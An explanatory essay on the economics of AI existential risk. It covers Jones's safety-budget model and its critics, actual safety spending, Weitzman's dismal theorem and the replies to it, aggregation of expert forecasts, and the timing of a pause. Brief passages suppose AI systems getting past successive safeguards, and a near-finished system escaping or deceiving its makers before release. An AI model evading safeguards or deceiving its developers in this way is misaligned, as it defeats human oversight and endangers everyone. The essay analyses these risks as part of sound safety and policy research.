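The average is also the solution to a different problem from the one a government faces. Jones finds the best budget for someone who knows exactly how dangerous AI is and how well safety spending works, repeats this for every possible world, and averages the results, whereas a government has to choose one budget without knowing which world it is in.

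Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that safety spending works as well as in Jones's baseline, and a four-in-five chance that it does nothing. Someone who doesn't know which case is real can expect only a fifth of the baseline benefit from each dollar, and by Jones's equation should spend nothing. Averaging the best budgets for the two cases, 15.8 per cent and zero, weighted by their probabilities, would instead give 3.2 per cent.

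Averaging the best budgets for different levels of risk can also give too low a figure. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2 per cent, the best budgets for those two risks average 15.8 per cent, but the best single budget is 18.2 per cent because the extra money does so much good if the risk is 2 per cent. For all of Jones's simulations together, his equation gives a best single budget of 10 or 11 per cent, compared with an average of 8.1. When every year's cost is counted, the best single budget is zero if the risk is somewhere between 0 and 2 per cent, and about 4 per cent of GDP a year if the range extends to 10 per cent.

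### What asteroid defence implies

Judith Chevalier, a Yale economist who commented on the paper, finds it hard to dispute that society should invest significantly in making AI safer (*Existential AI risk*, 2025). But she doubts that Covid or the value of a statistical life shows how much people are willing to pay. People who stayed home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and a country that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first, whereas a country that prevents extinction protects everyone, including those who paid nothing. Chevalier also looked at what governments spend on another threat to the whole species.

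In 2005, Congress told NASA to find at least 90 per cent of the near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger, but it provided little money at first. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing into it. Chevalier puts the total cost at $3 billion, which she considers generous.

She then estimates what the spending achieved. An asteroid big enough to threaten civilisation arrives about once in 700,000 years. One that could destroy a city arrives about once in 20,000 years, with a 2 per cent chance of hitting the United States. Together, these make the yearly risk about 2.4 in a million. She guesses that the programme halved this, which lowers the risk by 12 in a million over ten years. Across 340 million people, that is about 4,000 lives saved, at a cost of around $0.75 million each. At Jones's figure of $7.5 million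 per life, the same protection would have been worth about $30 billion.

The calculation is rough, as Chevalier says. It treats a strike on one American city as if it killed the whole population. Excluding asteroids that small raises the implied value of a life to about $1.2 million. She also counts only ten years of protection, though she thinks the reduction in risk may be permanent with some maintenance. Counting more years would lower the figure. Neither change comes close to closing the gap.

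Chevalier considers several explanations. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, contrary to the intuition discussed in the last section. Or they may care deeply but be unable to judge whether spending is adequate when probabilities are so small. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60 per cent of Americans called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA and only 9 per cent opposed it, which fits the second explanation better. Some countries may also be relying on others to pay. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and most countries spend nothing meaningful.

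She expects all this to be harder with AI, because even experts disagree about the odds and the public cannot check them. When she wrote, Congress and the president had kept planetary defence in the 2026 budget while cutting spending on AI risk.

Low spending on asteroid defense weakens Jones's appeal to Covid. If the sacrifices people made in 2020 are evidence of how much they value survival, so are the small sums they have spent on asteroid defense. Those small sums don't show that low spending is right, because governments may be making a mistake, and Jones is asking what they should do.

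### What counts as spending on safety

Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called the paper "admirably bold", but in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* he questions whether a society can separate safety spending from the pace of AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how quickly companies build AI. When he spoke, AI investment in the United States was about 1 per cent of GDP, so Jones's baseline safety budget would have been roughly 16 times as large. No research programme could absorb that much money, but the output lost by slowing AI development could easily be that large. Most of the 4 per cent of GDP that Americans gave up during Covid was also lost output.

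*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models an AI laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and research that makes it safer. The laboratory can expand safety research by taking computing power from either of the other two uses. Taking it from customers reduces the services they get now but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but delays the better services that customers would eventually get. Taking it from customers sacrifices less when they have a lot to gain from the most advanced AI being finished soon.

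In Gan's baseline, moving much of the customers' share to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is smaller. Cutting capability research as well improves these results by no more than one percentage point. The figures depend on how quickly safety research is assumed to reduce the danger, which Jones also had to guess.

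Lashkari also doubts the comparison with Covid. People could count Covid deaths, and the costs of fighting the virus were fairly clear. AI risk is more speculative, and it isn't obvious what the spending would achieve. He suggests climate change, which has more predictable trends, as another comparison, and estimates that about 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of US spending goes to preventing it. He also asks about catastrophes that kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power. The value of a statistical life doesn't measure how much people would pay to avoid those.

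Lashkari also makes a point that affects all of Jones's work. Studies find that when people's incomes rise by 10 per cent, the amount they will pay for safety rises by 5 to 10 per cent. With γ at 2, that amount should rise by about 22 per cent. Lashkari calculates that the studies imply a γ between 0.3 and 0.8, and in the earlier models a planner with a γ that low would risk almost certain extinction for a chance of unlimited wealth. The safety budget is less sensitive to γ because Jones sets the value of life directly from government figures, so γ there only determines how painful it is to give up a large share of income.

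Finally, Lashkari asks what a planner should do if nobody can settle on a probability. A cautious planner might choose the budget that does best under the worst probability that seems reasonable. Someone who thought the risk lay between 1 and 10 per cent would plan for 10. In Jones's model, with all ten years counted, that means spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, compared with 8.3 per cent for someone who settled on a risk of 5 per cent. Lashkari would also like a model in which people learn about the danger over time and adjust, instead of choosing once.

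### Do future generations have to count?

Many philosophers who worry about extinction appeal to the enormous number of people who might live later. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think this is the wrong argument to put to a democratic government. Many voters reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future people never existed. The argument also implies that, if trillions of future lives are at stake, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on people today for a minuscule reduction in risk, which voters would not accept.

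In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more spending than governments do now. They use Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the combined risk is 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent a decade if it stays constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and the world's population will stay below 9 billion until 2035. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe during the next decade is therefore about 1 per cent, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

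A programme that cut that risk by a tenth would save 340,000 American lives on average. If each life is valued at $10 million, the programme would be worth $3.4 trillion, slightly more than 1 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. Shulman and Thornley point to measures such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses and safer laboratories. They believe that a government guided by such calculations would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations. People who care about the distant future could still persuade voters to pay for additional measures that do little for people alive today, such as refuges to help civilisation recover from a catastrophe.

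The probabilities are easy to dispute. Ord's figure for AI is a personal judgement, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates they draw on "the most speculative". They reply that the estimates need not be accurate, because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. That holds for cheap measures, but less so when safety is expensive, as in Jones's model. With a risk of 1 per cent and all ten years of cost counted, optimal spending in his baseline is zero if only people now alive matter, and about 5 per cent of GDP a year if one future generation counts as well. Whether spending can be justified without counting future people therefore depends on how much the available measures cost.

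Someone who cares only about people now alive might still spend the money elsewhere. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten), notes that recommended health charities save a life in the developing world for about $5,000, which is 1/2,000 of the figure Jones uses. Jones asks what Americans would pay for their own safety, which is a reasonable question for their government. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible anywhere should instead compare AI safety with these charities, which is a stricter test. A billion dollars would save 200,000 people if the charities could keep finding opportunities at that price. Spending it on AI safety would save as many on average if it reduced the probability of extinction by 1 in 40,000.

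### What society spends now

Estimates of actual spending are rough. *Safety Spending at Scale* suggests that in 2025 the leading AI companies spent $400 million to $700 million on safety and philanthropists spent $150 million to $250 million, a total of less than $1 billion, not counting governments. The company figure includes training models on human feedback, which also makes products more useful, so spending aimed purely at preventing a catastrophe was probably lower. The total has still grown quickly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for 2017.

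One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion, over 300 times as much. Jones told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Growiec and Prettner also argue for massive spending and describe the current amount as close to zero, though the value of life in their model is so high that it would justify almost any budget that works.

Far more money goes into AI than into safety. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker* adds up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which came to $376.1 billion in 2025 and $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Company accounts don't separate AI from other data centres, but even a small part of those sums would be many times the safety total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that known spending on making society resilient to AI is small compared with overall investment. The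 largest item it lists is a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation to a group of causes that includes such work.

These comparisons make a stronger case for a large increase than for any particular total. An extra billion dollars a year would double the field's budget, and it would be worth its cost to Americans if it reduced the probability of extinction by only 1 in 250,000. At $310 billion, the required reduction is about 300 times greater. That much would also be hard to spend well. Roughly 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, so the budget would come to more than $280 million for each of them. *Safety Spending at Scale* identifies the supply of trained researchers as the main limit until spending reaches about $10 billion a year, and predicts that the difficulty of the problem and the capacity of institutions will matter more beyond that.

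Philanthropists may soon have much more to give. In September 2026, Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation Coefficient Giving, predicted that wealth from AI would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that this estimate covered all causes and depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Coefficient Giving already supports Redwood Research, a safety organisation that is funded by a $36 million grant. OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate OpenAI's AI agents.

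Anthropic has since listed its shares, but the money still depends on what AI companies are worth. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the field's main donors hold much of their wealth in AI, and asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter passed on an estimate of 10 per cent but would have guessed higher. Another wondered whether such a crash would matter much, since safety funding might be far less valuable if AI had stalled.

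## What models can and cannot say about tail risks

The safety budgets in the last section ranged from nothing to well over a tenth of national income, largely because nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is or how much money would help. Economists had already debated a similar problem in climate change. Martin Weitzman of Harvard claimed, in what he called the dismal theorem, that when we cannot learn from data how likely the worst outcomes are, those outcomes may outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis.

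### Why the expected loss becomes infinite

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) uses a model with two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption per person is 1 today and C in the future, after subtracting all climate damage. Weitzman works with the logarithm of C, Y = ln C. If Y is 0, future consumption equals today's, and if Y is −5, it is less than 1 per cent of today's. An extra unit of consumption adds C^(−γ) to utility, where γ is the risk-aversion coefficient. With γ at 2, halving a person's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to them.

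Weitzman asks how much people would give up today for one certain extra unit of consumption in the future. The answer is

E[M] = β × E[e^(−γY)]

where β is the weight on future welfare. If Y follows a bell curve (the normal distribution) and people know its mean μ and standard deviation s, this has a finite value, β × e^(−γμ + γ²s²/2).

If nobody knows s, which measures how far outcomes tend to stray from the average, people have to infer it from n observations, which Weitzman compares to the findings of n scientific studies. Each possible s gives a different bell curve, and people should average the curves, giving more weight to those that fit the observations better. Very wide curves get little weight, but they account for nearly all the probability of extreme outcomes. The averaged curve, a Student-t distribution, therefore has a fat tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but with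 any finite number it stays fatter than a bell curve's.

The table shows the effect when γ is 2 and the mean of Y is 0. It compares the case where people know that s is 1 with the case where they have estimated it at 1 from ten observations. Each entry is the probability density of an outcome multiplied by the value of an extra unit of consumption in that outcome.

| ln C | Consumption compared with today | Contribution if s is known | Contribution if s is an estimate |
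|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 14% | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.03 | 8.7 |
| −10 | 0.005% | less than a trillionth | 350 |
| −20 | 0.0000002% | practically zero | 120 million |

When people know s, the worst outcomes are so improbable that they hardly matter. When people have only an estimate of s, the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, so each row of the table adds more to the expected harm than the row above it. The total expected harm is infinite, and people would apparently give up almost anything today to protect the future.

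Weitzman keeps the total from being infinite by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He derives this minimum from λ, the value of a statistical life measured in years of consumption. His dismal theorem is that the total still rises without limit as λ rises, however many observations people have.

With γ at 2, people in this model would give up a share qλ/(1 + qλ) of their consumption to remove a probability q of a catastrophe that ends all life. If q is 0.5 per cent, the share is 33 per cent when λ is 100, 83 per cent when it is 1,000 and 98 per cent when it is 10,000. Weitzman considers 100 a rough value of λ for one person's life and presumes that the right value for civilisation is much higher, but he has no way of finding out how much higher.

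### What Weitzman recommends

He doesn't think society should spend all its income on preventing climate change. He wants analysts who leave out the worst cases to justify doing so, and he wants simulations to include losses of 99 per cent of consumption or more. He thinks researchers should put less effort into refining central estimates and more into studying the extremes and emergency measures that could thin the tail quickly, which for climate change might mean cooling the planet artificially. He also thinks economists should admit that their estimates could be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

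He also objects to treating small, imprecise probabilities as zero. Weitzman's *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) shows how much can depend on the shape of a tail. It fits two distributions to the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50 per cent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 per cent chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of 10°C or more is 1.4 per cent with the fat-tailed distribution and 7 in 10 million with the thin-tailed one, a 20,000-fold difference. Evidence about moderate warming cannot settle which distribution is right.

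### Putting a limit on the loss

William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions, which do not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. He developed the argument a year later.

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, they should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. He finds this unrealistic and suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death. At $7.5 million a life, the figure used in the last section, 8 billion deaths would cost $60 quadrillion. Deflecting the asteroid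 would then be worth $10 trillion only if the chance of a collision were above about 1 in 6,000.

Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite. In his simplified version of the theorem, γ must also exceed 1 plus the Pareto parameter, which is higher when the tail is thinner. He estimated this parameter from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimates varied, but with a parameter of 3, γ would have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than people's normal aversion to risk. This evidence is less reassuring about extinction, because wars and revolutions ruined some of these countries while the rest of the world kept functioning, and nobody can infer from these cases how often the whole world would collapse.

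In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), Robert Pindyck of MIT separates the theorem into a claim about probability and a claim about utility. He accepts that there are good reasons to expect fat tails but rejects the idea that an extra unit of consumption could ever be infinitely valuable. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution that both give about a 10 per cent chance of warming above 4.5°C. In his deliberately simple model, warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T. The table applies his formulas with γ set to 2 and assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising beyond a certain temperature.

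| Temperature at which the value stops rising | Expected value, thin tail | Expected value, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C (consumption down 83%) | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 15°C (consumption down 94%) | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a limit at 5°C, the case for preventing warming is stronger under the thin-tailed distribution, because it gives a higher probability of moderate damage. Pindyck concludes that knowing whether a tail is fat gives little guidance by itself.

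Weitzman had anticipated this reply, arguing that a limit replaces infinity with a large number whose size depends on where the analyst puts the limit. In Pindyck's model, for example, moving the limit from 5°C to 15°C more than doubles the fat-tailed figure. A finite value of life prevents the absurd conclusion that society should sacrifice everything, but people still have to decide how bad the worst outcome would be.

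### Why AI is a different case

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among possible disasters that might be as bad as catastrophic climate change. He thought climate change was the more critical problem, but admitted that this view might be "little more than raw intuition".

His theorem requires a long range of ever-worse outcomes. Extinction from AI is a single event, so the expected loss is its probability multiplied by the value of what people would lose. If an analyst thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10 per cent, the expected loss is the same as if the analyst knew it was 5.05 per cent. Uncertainty about the probability of one event does not create a fat tail the way uncertainty about the spread of climate damage does, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

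The expected loss from extinction can be infinite only if the possible loss has no upper limit. If only people now alive count, the expected loss is finite, because there are about 8 billion of them and each has a limited number of years left. Including future generations can make it infinite. Suppose there is a one-half chance that extinction would prevent 2 trillion future lives, a one-quarter chance that it would prevent 4 trillion, a one-eighth chance that it would prevent 8 trillion, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 trillion to the expected number of lives lost, so that number is infinite. Discounting future welfare usually prevents this, but many philosophers reject the reasons for discounting.

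The theorem fits AI disasters short of extinction better, because they vary in severity. A cyberattack might shut down one company, a country's power grid or most of the world economy, and we can infer little from past attacks about how often the largest would occur. For extinction, Pindyck makes a simpler and more useful point. He writes that if people face "a near-existential and not totally improbable threat" and can reduce it, they should do something, and they don't need to debate utility functions or tails to see this. With AI, people disagree about whether the threat is improbable and whether anyone knows how to reduce it.

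There is better evidence about the risk from asteroids, which Weitzman uses as a comparison. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids have hit the Earth and can track the ones nearby, but no comparable record exists for AI systems more capable than people.

### Several catastrophes at once

Even a good estimate of the danger from AI would not be enough to decide how much to spend on reducing it, because AI is only one of several threats. Pindyck imagines 12 possible catastrophes. People would pay 10 per cent of GDP to prevent any one of them if it were the only threat, but they cannot spend 120 per cent of GDP to prevent all 12.

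Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, illustrate the problem with an example of two future disasters, each of which will certainly halve consumption unless people prevent it. Preventing a disaster costs a fixed share of consumption now and later. With γ at 2, no discounting and consumption today set to 1, welfare is −1/(today's consumption) − 1/(future consumption).

If people prevent neither disaster, future consumption falls to a quarter and welfare is −1 − 4 = −5. They would give up at most 40 per cent of consumption to prevent one disaster and 60 per cent to prevent both. Suppose each disaster costs 35 per cent of consumption to prevent. Each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, because 40 is more than 35, yet welfare is −4.62 if people prevent one disaster and −4.73 if they prevent both. They should prevent only one, because once they have paid for the first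 project, the second is worth only 33 per cent of their remaining consumption, which is less than the 35 per cent it costs.

People also cannot solve the problem by dealing with the worst threat first. Martin and Pindyck give an example of three catastrophes in which preventing the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost. If people could prevent only one, they should choose the first, but the best policy is to prevent only the other two. Martin and Pindyck also apply their method to seven real dangers: a deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. A chart from their article, reproduced in Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?*, shows that the best choice of which to prevent depends in a complicated way on risk aversion and patience.

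These interactions matter when projects are large compared with the economy. An ordinary cost-benefit test is a reasonable guide for a safety programme that costs $100 billion a year, about 0.3 per cent of US GDP, because the programme would leave plenty of money for vaccines and nuclear security. But a programme that cost 15.8 per cent of GDP, as in Jones's baseline, would compete with every other form of protection.

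In the two-disaster example, the second disaster makes preventing the first more valuable, because poorer people get more from each unit of consumption they keep. Extinction risks have the opposite effect on each other. If other dangers give humanity a 20 per cent chance of dying out soon anyway, eliminating the risk from AI saves only 80 per cent as much expected future welfare as it would without them.

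### How averaging opinions can decide the answer

Without past frequencies, analysts have to use people's opinions about AI, and these differ enormously. One expert might put the probability of extinction at 0.1 per cent and another, equally respected, at 10 per cent.

Expert estimates of 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent have an arithmetic mean of 5.05 per cent and a geometric mean of 1 per cent. In Jones's model with γ at 2 and 10 per cent growth, the highest acceptable risk was 4.9 per cent. From the same estimates, a planner who uses the arithmetic mean would therefore reject AI, and one who uses the geometric mean would adopt it. With every year's cost counted, Jones's baseline safety budget would be about 8 per cent of GDP a year using the arithmetic mean and zero using the geometric mean.

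The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of two experts is right and each is equally likely to be that one. But it gives great influence to whoever names the highest number. If nine people say 0.01 per cent and a tenth person says 50 per cent, the arithmetic mean is about 5 per cent, almost entirely because of the tenth person's estimate.

The geometric mean treats the difference between 0.1 and 1 per cent as equal to the difference between 1 and 10 per cent. This makes sense if each opinion is a noisy reading of the same evidence, since evidence multiplies the odds of an event. For the ten people above, the geometric mean is only 0.02 per cent. It also has an obvious defect: a single answer of zero makes the result zero, whatever everyone else believes.

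Sometimes no average of experts' estimates is right. Suppose two experts both start at a probability of 10 per cent, and each then learns a different, independent fact that halves the odds. Both now estimate 5.3 per cent, so any average is also 5.3 per cent. Someone who knew both facts would halve the odds twice and estimate 2.7 per cent.

Nordhaus made a related criticism of Weitzman, who had estimated the chance of extreme warming by averaging the upper ends of 22 studies' ranges. Averaging gives a study with 10 observations as much influence as one with 10,000. In Nordhaus's example, this makes the upper end more than 15 times as high as it would be if the analyst combined all the data. AI forecasters rarely have separate data to combine. Many have read the same arguments, so fifty similar forecasts may contain little more information than five.

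### Planning for the worst plausible model

One can also avoid choosing a single probability. Maxmin, the cautious rule that Lashkari suggested for safety budgets, can also be used to decide whether to adopt AI at all.

In Jones's example, total welfare is 325 without AI and 341.7 with AI if humanity survives. If the plausible probabilities of extinction range from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the planner uses the 10 per cent figure. Expected welfare with AI is then 307.5, which is less than 325, so the planner rejects AI.

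A more flexible method assumes that even the plausible models may be wrong. The planner imagines an opponent who responds to each policy by choosing the most damaging probabilities, but pays a penalty for straying too far from the models that experts believe. *An integral transformation approach to differential games* (2025), which applies the method to climate policy, describes the opponent as a "malevolent player". Mudekereza uses this version:

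V = min over p of { E_p[u] + θ × min over q of R(p‖q) }

Here q is one of the models that the planner finds plausible, p is the opponent's choice, and R is relative entropy, which measures how different p is from q. The number θ sets the size of the penalty. A low θ lets the opponent choose a p further from q, so it represents a more cautious planner.

Suppose the planner's only model gives AI a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. When θ is 200, the opponent raises the probability to 5.3 per cent, and the planner adopts AI because doing so is worth 332.9 after adding the penalty, which is more than 325. When θ is 100, the opponent raises the probability to 24 per cent, adoption is worth 315.9, and the planner refuses. The decision depends on θ, and no fact about AI determines what θ should be. Mudekereza shows how to estimate it from people's choices, but that would measure how cautious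 they are, which may differ from how cautious they should be.

*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza 2025) begins with experts who disagree about AI, some expecting medical advances and others lost jobs or even human extinction. Its main result is that a planner who fears that everyone's model may be wrong will adopt one person's belief instead of blending them all, because a blend is artificial. If one expert's probability is 0.1 per cent and another's is 10 per cent, the blend is a number that neither holds. Considering all the blends alongside the original beliefs makes no difference, since the worst case is always one of the original beliefs. The planner can average beliefs under narrower conditions, which include people having different tastes and at least some beliefs in common.

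This caution is limited in Mudekereza's model, because the planner first picks the belief under which the best available policy produces the most welfare, and only then guards against errors in that belief. With the two experts above, the planner starts from the more optimistic expert's 0.1 per cent belief, because it makes adopting AI look more attractive.

### When tiny probabilities take over

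Critics of worst-case planning object that anyone can imagine a terrible outcome with a tiny probability. A planner who counts every such outcome will spend everything on preventing remote disasters, like the people in Nordhaus's asteroid example. The planner may also be unable to choose, because refusing a technology can be dangerous too. The policy therefore depends on which scenarios the planner accepts as plausible. Suppose the planner accepts that, without AI, humanity has a 20 per cent chance of dying in a pandemic that AI would have prevented. Refusing AI then has a worst case of 260, which is below the 307.5 for adopting it, so the maxmin rule now recommends adoption.

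A planner who responds to tail risks by ignoring any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million, can miss a combined risk well above it. If a thousand independent dangers each have a probability of one in two million, the chance that at least one occurs is about 1 in 2,000, but the planner would ignore them all. Weitzman considers such thresholds arbitrary.

Putting a finite value on the loss from extinction works better, because the expected loss then shrinks along with the probability. If the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $7.5 million each, removing a 1-in-10-billion chance of extinction is worth about $255,000 to the United States. That might pay for a small study but would not dominate a national budget. Someone who places infinite value on humanity's future cannot use this approach.

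The objection is also weaker for AI than for Nordhaus's asteroid. Many experts put the danger at around 1 per cent or higher, and people buy insurance against much smaller risks. If the true probability is one in a billion, those experts' estimates are far too high, but it is still reasonable to take a 1 per cent risk seriously.

### What near-misses could add

Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to record a human extinction. Near-misses are more informative. If a catastrophe would require several safeguards to fail in turn, people can count how often the early ones fail, even though the last has always held.

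Suppose that over several years, AI systems get past every safeguard but the last on 30 occasions, and the last safeguard stops them each time. If the occasions are independent and similar, a last safeguard that fails 10 per cent of the time would still produce a record this good about 4 per cent of the time. The record almost rules out a failure rate of 50 per cent, but not one of 5 per cent. An analyst could also use the record to estimate how many such incidents occur each year, then multiply that number by the possible failure rates to get a range for the yearly hazard.

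The calculation can mislead if a single flaw disables several safeguards at once, or if later systems can defeat defences that stopped earlier ones. Reported near-misses might also increase only because people are looking harder. Still, near-miss records could shift some of the disagreement from the overall probability to its parts, some of which people can measure.

### What the models can establish

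Economic models of AI risk can establish:

- **Thresholds.** A model can show how high a risk would have to be to change a decision, or how much a safety programme would have to reduce it to be worth the cost.
- **Sensitivities.** A model can reveal which assumptions matter most. In Growiec and Prettner's calculations, for instance, the acceptable risk depends heavily on γ.
- **Consistency.** Suppose someone values a life at $7.5 million, puts the risk of extinction at 5 per cent, and believes that spending 1 per cent of US GDP a year for ten years would cut that risk by a tenth. The cut would be 1 in 200, and the programme needs only 1 in 820 to be worthwhile, so this person cannot consistently reject it as too expensive.

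They cannot establish:

- **The probability of catastrophe.** Drawing it at random millions of times, as Jones did in his simulations, shows what follows from a range of guesses but doesn't improve the guesses.
- **The mechanism.** A model can assume that AI might kill everyone, but it takes research on actual AI systems to find out how that could happen.
- **Whether safety spending works.** The effect of an extra billion dollars depends on what researchers discover with it.

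## Does going slower reduce the risk?

In most of the models described so far, a planner either accepts AI or refuses it. The pause letter was a proposal to delay the technology a little, which economists treat as a question of timing. Waiting deprives people of AI's benefits for a while, so it is worthwhile only if something improves in the meantime. AI might become safer, people might learn how dangerous it is, or society might grow rich enough to protect itself better.

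### What a year's delay costs the living

Suppose, as Jones does, that AI would cut the death rate from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent. Waiting a year would then cause about 40 million extra deaths, or half a per cent of the people now alive. Extinction would kill all 8 billion, so for the delay to benefit the living, it must lower the probability of extinction by about half a percentage point.

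The exact figure depends on how dangerous AI is at the start. At death rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, people can expect to live another 100 and 200 years. If launching AI today carries a probability p of extinction, it gives them 200(1 − p) years on average. If they wait a year, 99 per cent of them survive it, and the average is about 1 + 198(1 − p′), where p′ is the probability of extinction after another year's work on safety. Waiting is better if

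p − p′ > (1 − 2p)/198

The delay must lower p by at least 0.49 percentage points when p is 1 per cent, and by at least 0.40 points when p is 10 per cent. When p is 50 per cent, any reduction is enough, because AI then adds nothing to life expectancy and people lose nothing by waiting.

A six-month pause would have to lower the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point (1 in 400), plus roughly 1 in 500 to make up for lost consumption. That is a large reduction to expect from six months of research. The required reduction is smaller if narrower systems, which the pause letter would have exempted, deliver some of the cures anyway. It is much smaller for anyone who values future generations. If extinction is ten times as bad as the individual deaths, a year's delay has to reduce the risk by only 1 in 2,000.

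### Choosing the length of a pause

Houlden added a pause to Jones's growth model, leaving out the possibility that AI lengthens lives. The economy grows at 2 per cent a year without AI and 30 per cent with it, and the hazard while AI runs is 1 per cent a year. Houlden first tried a six-month pause that lowers this hazard to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. The effect on total welfare ranged from a loss of around 0.4 per cent to a gain of 3.27 per cent. The pause raised welfare only when γ was close to 1 and either the discount rate was low or the hazard fell to 0.9 per cent.

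Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the hazard falling by 10 or 20 per cent for each year of waiting. In the original results, pauses of several years were worthwhile when γ was close to 1, and no pause was worthwhile at the higher values. In August 2025 Houlden posted a correction. The program had stopped at the best answer near its starting point instead of searching the whole range. With the new code, pauses are worthwhile in more cases.

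If γ is 2, the discount rate is 2 per cent and the hazard falls by 10 per cent a year, the best plan in this model is to wait about 14 years and then run AI for about 6. The total risk of extinction is then 1.5 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent if the planner starts at once and runs AI for the best length of time. Even a six-month pause raises welfare slightly in this example, which casts some doubt on the original six-month results as well.

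Bostrom leaves out growth and concentrates on deaths. His gain in life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400 means that AI lowers the death rate from 2.5 per cent a year to about 0.07 per cent. This makes delay far more expensive. If m₀ is the death rate now, m₁ the rate after a successful launch and P the current probability that launching kills everyone, people who want to live as long as possible should keep waiting while P falls each year by more than

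m₀(1 − P) − m₁

When P is small, this is about 2.4 percentage points a year, five times the figure in Jones's example. The table applies the rule to Bostrom's death rates. Each column assumes that safety research removes a constant proportion of the remaining risk, so a fall of 10 per cent in the first year reduces a 20 per cent risk to 18 per cent.

| Risk at the start | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
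|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months | Wait 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 1.7 years |

If research is very slow, waiting gains too little to be worthwhile, and if it is very fast, a short wait achieves most of what a long one would. Bostrom also finds this pattern, with the best wait being longest when research moves at a moderate rate. Discounting the future usually lengthens the best wait, because people then care less about the distant centuries AI might add to their lives and more about surviving the next few decades. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

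Bostrom's most practical suggestion is to pause once a superintelligent system exists but before anyone releases it. He expects safety research to go fastest then, because researchers can study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then delay release for some months or a few years, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Under the pause letter's proposal, laboratories would stop earlier, before training the next generation of models. Bostrom's plan is better if a finished system is safe to keep in a laboratory. But if such a system could escape or deceive its makers, the danger may begin before anyone decides to release it.

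In his model, people can also test the system as they go, and each test fails with a probability equal to the system's true risk. Testing quickly exposes a system with a 95 per cent risk, which would pass three tests in a row only about once in 8,000 attempts. But a system with a 20 per cent risk would pass all three 51 per cent of the time, and one with a 10 per cent risk 73 per cent of the time, so a few passes hardly distinguish them. When tests are available, the best plan is a rule for responding to the results rather than a date fixed in advance, but the rule is useful only if the people in charge are willing to follow it.

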